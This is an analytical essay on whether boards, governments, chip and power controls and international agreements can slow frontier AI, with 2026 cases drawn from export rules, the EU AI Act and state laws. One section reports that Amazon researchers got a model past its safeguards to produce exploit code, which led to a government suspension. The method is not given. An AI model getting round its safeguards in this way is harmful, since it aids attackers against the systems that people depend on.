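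On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which controlled the company and owed no duty to its investors, dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

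The episode shows that legal authority over an AI company can have little effect when the company's staff and its main supplier of money and computing power oppose the people who hold it. Under the test for steering, the board had the means to act, but its decision didn't last. The directors hadn't ordered anyone to slow down, so the episode doesn't show what would happen to a board that did.

OpenAI has since changed its structure. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the company's own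 rules would allow it. The company's directors must consider only its mission when they decide questions of safety. These are real formal powers, but nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, which makes it less likely that one board would overrule the other. OpenAI's August and September accounts of its pauses mention no order from either board.

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees would have no financial stake in Anthropic and would gain the right, in stages, to elect a majority of its directors. Those directors could replace a chief executive who refused to slow down, or one who slowed down too readily. The trustees don't approve individual training runs, so their influence depends on whom they choose for the board. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority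 of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included that rule as a safeguard in case the trust worked badly, but it means the trustees' authority over investors depends partly on those investors leaving it in place.

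## Can governments make developers obey?

Governments can intervene in companies' decisions about pausing. They can ask a developer to do something, require it to, or stop it outright. A company can refuse a request without penalty, but it may be penalized for refusing a requirement. Each measure works if it gets a developer to do something it would not otherwise have done. That is often hard to establish, because companies like to present what they were already doing as cooperation.

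### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Going by the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company undertakes to:

- monitor its models during training and use, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems in unintended ways
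- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check them independently
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed

Nobody can enforce the accord. It creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company picks its own examiner, whose findings go to the company's board. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

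It is hard to find anything the accord changed. More than two weeks before it, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI already had a safety committee above the company. Meta and xAI had promised less, so any effect is more likely to be found at those companies, for instance if either hired an auditor it didn't have in September. Even then the government could claim little credit, since the signatories wrote that they were committed to these steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies".

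Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The president can give Clayton staff and access to intelligence, but the power to fine developers or enter their premises would require a statute, which Congress has not passed.

### Examining models before release

The US government has gained more by asking developers for access to their models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic had had similar agreements since 2024. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements. Developers often hand over versions with weakened safeguards, or none, so that officials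 can see what a model would do for an attacker, as NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* explains. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

These agreements gave officials access they would otherwise have lacked. It is much less clear whether a developer has ever changed or delayed a model because of CAISI's findings, and CAISI has no power to make one do so.

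The White House considered going further that spring. An early draft of an executive order would have made review mandatory, and under a later one the government would have asked for access 90 days before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after objections from his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI, as quoted in binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

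The US executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order's official text, states that nothing in the section on this arrangement authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

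On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the framework. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it didn't disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test of hacking ability would help hackers. But the secrecy also means outsiders can't tell which models officials have examined, or whether any developer acted on the results.

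### What the law requires

Binding rules for frontier developers do exist, in Europe and in some American states:

| Law | Developers with the main duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Any that supply such models in the EU, with extra duties above roughly 10^25 training operations | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
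| California's SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Revenue above $500 million and a frontier model | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A company with a turnover of $50 billion a year could face a penalty of $1.5 billion in Europe. The $1 million penalty for a violation in California equals about ten minutes of its turnover.

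The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. By early December 2026, it had held these powers for only four months. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. At that pace, a fine for an AI developer would come in 2028. Requests for information can stay confidential, so the Commission could use its powers for some time before outsiders could judge their effect.

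Companies' earlier behaviour is a little more informative. In 2025 the Commission offered developers a code of practice as an easier way to show that they complied with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The year before, Meta had withheld a model from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation. European rules can evidently change what a company does, but they weren't meant to keep products out of Europe, and doing so doesn't slow the development of the most advanced models.

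California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The leading companies had already published frameworks before the law required it. The law added a penalty for companies that break their own framework, but a company may change its framework if it publishes and explains the change. The law would therefore not have forced Anthropic to keep the pledge to pause that it dropped in February. Because the law holds companies to their current promises, it also gives their lawyers a reason to recommend promising less.

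New York will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Both states' laws should make it easier to find out what happens inside laboratories, but neither gives officials a general power to stop a training run.

The federal government has been working against some state rules. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that a bipartisan draft bill from June would temporarily override certain state AI laws. The government evidently thinks that law can constrain AI companies, since it is fighting these rules.

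### How Beijing does it

China has required something like a licence for public AI services since 2023. A company usually has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public. Beijing can also press companies to comply less formally, through state investors, Communist Party committees inside companies, and the memory of its recent crackdown on technology companies.

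In July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable users' custom humanlike agents before Chinese regulations on humanlike AI services were due to take effect on the 15th, the *South China Morning Post* reported. This is good evidence that the state caused the change, because two competitors gave up a similar feature just before the same deadline.

They gave up only a feature of a consumer product, though. The registration rules apply to services for the public and leave a company free to train a model or use it internally. Beijing could probably impose much harsher limits if it wanted to. In the July case, Chinese developers obeyed a rule about how people use AI, but only an order limiting how capable their models may become would test whether they'd obey that too.

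### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The American government affected a developer more with one letter than with its executive order and the accord combined. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June the company received an order concerning both versions, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

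In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States and even if that person worked for Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. The order restricted only foreigners' access, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

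Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including much weaker ones and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but its account is the most detailed explanation of the suspension by anyone directly involved. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter.

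The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce had used export controls, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of them against a particular frontier model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two problems. First, Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses connected with certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. Second, people who use Fable 5 receive its answers but not its code or trained parameters, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has exported the model to them. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce's best reply may be that a rival could ask a model enough questions to train an imitation on the answers.

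In July the official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic obeyed the same evening, while publicly disagreeing. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. It had also promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes Lutnick's announcement that his department had worked with the company to "analyze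 and approve Fable 5". Less than a month earlier Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement. The disclaimer applied to only one section of the order, so Commerce could act under export law without breaching it, but in practice Fable 5 had needed the government's permission to return.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer doing something it would not otherwise have done. Anthropic said at the time that it thought the order was wrong, and its customers could see that the models were gone. The episode probably affected other companies too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such a request is harder to refuse when the government has just shut down a competitor's best product.

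The suspension was less impressive as an attempt to steer. American officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, then acted on another company's report three days after the launch. If Anthropic's tests were right, people could still have got the same help from other models throughout the 18-day suspension. The government had the power to stop a model and used it quickly, but it seems to have had a poor idea of whether that model was more dangerous than the ones it left running.

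Unlike most rules, the order applied to the use of models inside the laboratory, where they might have been helping to build their successors. It restricted who at Anthropic could use them, because it covered the company's foreign employees. It didn't stop Anthropic from training any models.

### The Pentagon's demand

Making Anthropic do something turned out to be harder than making it stop. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed the company to drop its limits on the military use of Claude, and Anthropic refused to give up those on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars defence contractors from using its technology. Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also gave the government six months to stop using Anthropic's tools.

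Anthropic sued, and later in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures and called the thinking behind the label "Orwellian". In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law. In June Hegseth rejected the company's petition against the designation, and the litigation was still unresolved, according to Fortune (2026).

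Anthropic had kept its limits up to that point. It lost government business, but its record share sale in November suggests that it could afford the loss. A government that is one customer among many can punish a supplier without getting what it asked for. Compelling the company might have worked better. The Defense Production Act lets a president make companies give priority to certain government orders, but no one has tested whether he could use it to make a developer change a model's behaviour.

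The dispute also raises the question of how much power the government should have over releases. Juan Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that letting officials help choose a model's first users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic had been in such a conflict for months when Lutnick's letter arrived. Nothing in the public record proves that the two were connected, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the government issued the order in secret and gave no reason. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and asked for a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

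### Congress after the midterms

The elections of November 2026 made such a statute somewhat more likely. Democrats won control of Congress and will take over from the Republicans in January. In December several bills and discussion drafts were circulating, some of them with support from both parties, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The leading proposals would:

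- set federal safety standards for AI systems
- require continuous independent evaluation of frontier models
- make companies report incidents
- impose transparency rules on high-risk models

Some members also want certain companies to keep a "kill switch" that could shut down their systems after a breach, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence permanently. Lawmakers haven't agreed on which of these ideas to put in a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state laws.

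Trump is the larger obstacle. He dislikes anything that might hold the industry back, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. The framework the White House sent to Congress in March covered children's safety, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks Democrats might do well to align their proposals with it. A bill that did so could pass without affecting frontier development, unless its sponsors managed to add provisions on AI safety.

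The new majority's committees don't need Trump's signature to call executives to testify or to subpoena documents, including training schedules and internal test results. That wouldn't slow developers down directly, but it could show the public whether the delays of 2026 were real.

### Weak, or strong and unwilling?

This record can be read as a sign that the state is weak. Its main testing body, CAISI, has no permanent legal standing and depends on developers' cooperation. The state has also struggled to keep expert staff there, partly through its own actions. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to run CAISI, and was pushed out after four days. The *Washington Post* reported that White House officials were worried about his links to Anthropic.

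The other reading is that the state is strong but doesn't want to use its power. The White House rejected stricter drafts of its June order, and Trump's Justice Department went to court against a state that had passed a binding law. When Commerce did act in June, the country's leading safety-minded developer switched off its best models within hours, even though a court might well have rejected Commerce's legal grounds.

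For releases in the United States, the second reading is much closer to the truth. It is less convincing for development inside laboratories, where the government can't yet choose well among models it has barely seen and has no tested way to stop a training run. Unwillingness partly explains these limits too, since a mandatory review would have given officials years of practice by the time they needed it.

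The government's power over releases is also less secure than Anthropic's quick compliance suggests. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable 5 order on 23 June, arguing that access to a model isn't an export. If a court agrees in this or a later case, Commerce will lose the only tool Washington has used to take a frontier model off the market. A president who wanted to do it again would probably need the kind of law that Trump has resisted.

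## Do controls on chips and power let anyone set the pace?

A government with no tested way to stop a training run could still withhold what the run needs. Frontier training takes a great deal of electricity and many thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can supply. The AI supply chain has several chokepoints, which are stages with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny others access.

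### From the lithography machine to the grid

Factories make AI chips by using light to print designs onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes machines that print with it. TSMC uses these machines to make chips for Nvidia and others. Each chip goes into a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the chip working. Cloud companies then install the chips in data centres, which need a connection to the electricity grid.

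| Step | Dominant supplier | Who has legal power over it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | The Dutch government, which licenses exports, and Washington, through the American technology in the machines |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan's government, and Washington, through the American tools TSMC uses |
| Memory | SK Hynix, followed by Samsung and Micron | South Korea's government for the first two, and Washington for Micron and for foreign memory made with American technology |
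| Chip design | Nvidia | Washington |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | National and local authorities at each site, and Washington for exported chips |
| Grid connection | No single company; local utilities and grid operators | State or national energy regulators |

Washington has so much reach abroad because it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Since November, for example, foreign factories have needed an American licence to transfer certain advanced chips if Washington hasn't approved the designer, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Designers in Israel who lacked approval faced immediate disruption.

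Nvidia's position is weaker than it was a few years ago, when it had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, and Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of all AI computing power at a little over 60 per cent. But TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips and most of its competitors' chips, so the supply of AI chips still depends heavily on one company.

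### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the standard argument for governing AI through computing power, or compute. Training also needs data and algorithms, but compute has four advantages for a regulator:

- It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power.
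- It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip.
- It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and the operations they perform.
- Its supply is concentrated, and new suppliers take years to appear. EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

An algorithm has almost none of these properties. Once researchers publish it, anyone can use it without taking it away from anyone else. A thief can also copy a trained model, and running the copy takes far less hardware than training the original. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, which recalls Bostrom's point that nuclear restraint depended on a scarce material.

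The paper lists many possible uses for this power. A register of chips would show governments who could train a frontier model, and might help rival states check each other's compliance with a treaty. Other schemes would require several parties to consent to a risky training run, or would change the overall pace of AI progress. The paper's contributors disagree about which of these are desirable, and warn that several need basic research and could concentrate power dangerously.

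No government has yet used chips to slow the whole field. The United States uses them to keep China behind.

### The chip that Beijing didn't want

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip now two generations behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of Nvidia's shipments to American customers, and an independent laboratory has to test the chips in the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff on them.

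On 20 November 2026 Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He attributed a "paucity of orders" to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Orders were small compared with what Washington would have allowed, but not necessarily because Chinese companies had no use for the chip. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these products to China, but didn't explain why.

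The stock in Hong Kong is large by Chinese standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measures computing power in units of one H100, an older Nvidia chip with about the same rated speed as the H200. Google held about 5 million units, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the total was about 20 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, or about a million, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. Beijing was therefore holding back more than half as much computing power as Chinese companies had owned a year earlier.

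Its reason was to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and the domestic industry is growing. In the first half of 2026 Nvidia had 34 per cent of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (The Standard, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that export controls hand this market to Huawei. That is a serious drawback of the controls, because a supplier that loses its customers also loses its leverage over them. But Chinese factories still can't buy EUV machines, and Nvidia still dominated frontier training in July, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

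### Renting what one can't import

A Chinese company can also rent time on a chip in another country instead of importing one. The Commerce Department tried to close this route with a rule released on 16 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American buyers.

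"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. To get a chip's rating, officials multiply its speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its rating is about 15,800, and 12 million is equivalent to about 760 of them. (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a similar estimate of 750.)

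That is a small fraction of what frontier developers use. If 750 H100s ran for a year at 40 per cent of their rated speed for ordinary 16-bit training, they would perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, just under the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would take them more than ten years. A developer could rent fewer chips at each of many sites, but chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, and the rule counts linked data centres as one.

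The rule may not be legally secure. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it reverses Commerce's earlier position on cloud computing, and Commerce had itself supported a bill to give it authority over rented computing power. The law firm also sees signs of a split within the government. Commerce said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Earlier in the year, Commerce's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three unnamed people in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A Chinese developer planning a data centre has reason to doubt that any American rule will stay in force for the centre's lifetime.

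### Smuggling, and one company's weight

On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had broken export law or knowingly diverted any chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said that the supply chain was too complicated to track and that the chips passed through "our customers' customers' customer".

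His account of Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, illustrates the difficulty. Data centres often left computers in their boxes for weeks or months before installing them. Nvidia tried to inspect Megaspeed's shipments, but Megaspeed blocked some checks, and Nvidia's general counsel put it on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is still investigating.

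Compute is therefore harder to detect than people who argue for governing it suggest. A working cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but a chip in a box draws no power and looks like any other freight. The US government was also relying partly on Nvidia to find out where its chips went. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast said, after hearing the general counsel, that Nvidia probably had "controls like a video game chip making company". The bipartisan Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.

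Chip smuggling into China seems too small to close the gap with the American cloud companies, which would take millions of chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024. That would add at most about a tenth to the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned a year later. Reports suggest that tens of thousands more followed in 2025.

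The hearing also showed how much Nvidia matters to the government that regulates it. Huang had left his post in November over undisclosed ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and on 17 November the chair of Nvidia's board said the board didn't intend to bring him back. Trump called Huang twice during his absence, and Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). The board reinstated him on 23 November. Trump has acknowledged that he supported Huang partly because the stock market was falling.

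A president who worries about how losing one company's chief executive would affect share prices will find it harder to restrict that company's sales. Still, Nvidia doesn't always get its way. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the administration never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell chips from its more advanced Blackwell generation to China.

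### How far behind is China?

By most published estimates, Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by months. (An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public, and the leading ones are now Chinese.) Epoch AI estimates a gap of about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. The real gap could be wider if American companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

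The difference in computing power would suggest a much longer lag. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about 14 times the Chinese share. The world's total has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If Chinese companies' compute grew at that rate, they would need a little over two years to reach the amount those five owned at the end of 2025.

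So Chinese developers either get more from each chip they own than this comparison suggests, or have access to chips that it leaves out. They can rent chips abroad, learn from published research, and train on the answers of American models. American cloud companies also use much of their compute to serve customers and run other products, so the gap between the largest American and Chinese training runs is probably smaller than the gap in chip ownership.

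None of this shows what the controls achieved, because nobody can observe the same years without them. A four-month lag might mean that they had little effect, or that China would have caught up or taken the lead if it could have bought chips freely. Smuggling and overseas rental are evidence that the controls have some effect, since buyers wouldn't resort to them if they could get enough chips at home. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Beijing's refusal of the H200s suggests that the controls matter less, though the government may only be accepting slower progress now to build up its own chip industry.

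A better test would come if Beijing let the chips in Hong Kong through. If Chinese models then caught up noticeably over the following year, while little else changed, it would be reasonable to conclude that a chip shortage had been holding them back.

The lag also limits how much time a joint American slowdown could gain. By these estimates, the most it could gain would be four to seven months, well short of the one or two years Amodei hoped export controls would provide.

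### A limit that wears away

The comparison with uranium partly fails because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, whereas a bomb still needs its scarce material. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

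Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train today. After t months, a model just as good would take:

operations needed = 10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

The data centre with 750 H100s, just under the limit in the November rule, could then train it much sooner:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | Over 10 years |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^25 | About 16 months |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | About 2 months |

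Officials would have to halve the limit every eight months to keep that model out of reach, and they would soon be looking for very small sites. A data centre with 750 H100s needs roughly a megawatt of electricity, too little to stand out among ordinary commercial buildings.

The paper's estimate of the halving time ranges from five to 14 months, so two years of progress could reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3 to 28. Developers also need compute to discover and test better algorithms, so a shortage of chips may slow the improvements that would offset it. If AI systems take over much of this research, though, the limit could weaken faster.

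Better algorithms also help the leaders, so a country with a fourteenth of its rival's compute can stay behind even as both become more efficient. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead for longer than they can keep any particular capability out of reach. This makes them better suited to winning a race than to preventing anyone from ever building a dangerous system.

### Sites and electricity

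Chips are useless without power. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). This need for power gives local authorities influence they lack at every earlier step. A county can veto a site, and a utility or state regulator can delay its connection to the grid.

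Texas can do more than most states because it runs most of its grid itself, largely outside federal regulation. In August 2026 it paused grid approvals, which can delay data centres waiting for a connection but does not affect those already running. Developers can also build in other states or generate their own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis.

Officials who delay data centres are usually trying to protect other customers from blackouts and higher bills. Any slowing of AI would be a side effect, though it could be large if many states acted at once, and it would fall mainly on American companies. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so an American power shortage would work against the lead that the export controls are meant to protect.

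### Who gets the chips, and how many there are

American chip controls affect who gets advanced chips much more than how many are made. The investment bank Jefferies expected the November rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were already waiting. If she is right, the chips will go to another customer, quite possibly a leading American AI company.

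Export controls let Washington make training large models slower and more expensive for Chinese developers, as long as smuggling, Huawei's chips and better algorithms don't make up the difference. The controls don't set the pace of frontier development, because export law doesn't apply when an American company buys American chips for a data centre at home. Limiting those purchases would probably take a new statute, and the administration wants American companies to go faster.

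The total supply of chips could matter more in a few years. The top laboratories don't yet hold most of the world's AI compute, so they can increase their compute faster than the total supply grows by taking a larger share. Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of it, their compute can grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so speeding up chip production further would be very hard.

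At that point TSMC and ASML would help set the pace whenever they decided how many factories or machines to build, but they would be responding to expected orders, not trying to steer. The governments that license them could steer by capping production, and could begin without China's consent. But the machines already in factories would keep working, so a cap on new ones would take years to have much effect. The American, Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments would also all have to maintain the cap while their own companies lost sales.

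## Can rival states hold a technology back together?

A cap on chipmaking would need cooperation among four friendly governments. A lasting limit on frontier AI would also need the United States and China to agree, since either could carry on after the other stopped. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* that many people are too quick to dismiss such an agreement as hopeless.

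Grace points out that the world leaves most possible technologies unbuilt. Many would be useless, but some valuable ones advance slowly because people worry about safety or ethics. Her examples include genetically modified food, nuclear power and geoengineering. Small obstacles can also delay a technology that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

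Penicillin was neglected rather than deliberately held back, though, and a country that turns down modified crops doesn't usually fear that a rival will use them against it. More relevant precedents for AI are cases in which people held back on purpose while others could have gained by going ahead.

### Four precedents

In July 1974 a committee of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. Some would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and others would have put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody inspected laboratories, but the field was small, and anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results. Berg later said that researchers everywhere had kept to the moratorium.

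The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with precautions that depended on the risk. The US National Institutes of Health then made rules for the research it funded. In 1977 a team in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used a gene carrier that the institutes hadn't yet certified. So scientists kept to a short pause that required little sacrifice, but at least one team broke the rules when it was competing to be first.

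States had much more to gain from nuclear weapons. In 1963 John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, nearly all other countries promised not to acquire the bomb. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors measure it and use seals and cameras to check that none goes missing.

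The nuclear non-proliferation system has failed several times. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites until the Gulf War of 1991. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Where the treaty worked, inspectors had help from the superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer nuclear states, and the United States protected its allies and put pressure on those that began weapons work, such as South Korea and Taiwan.

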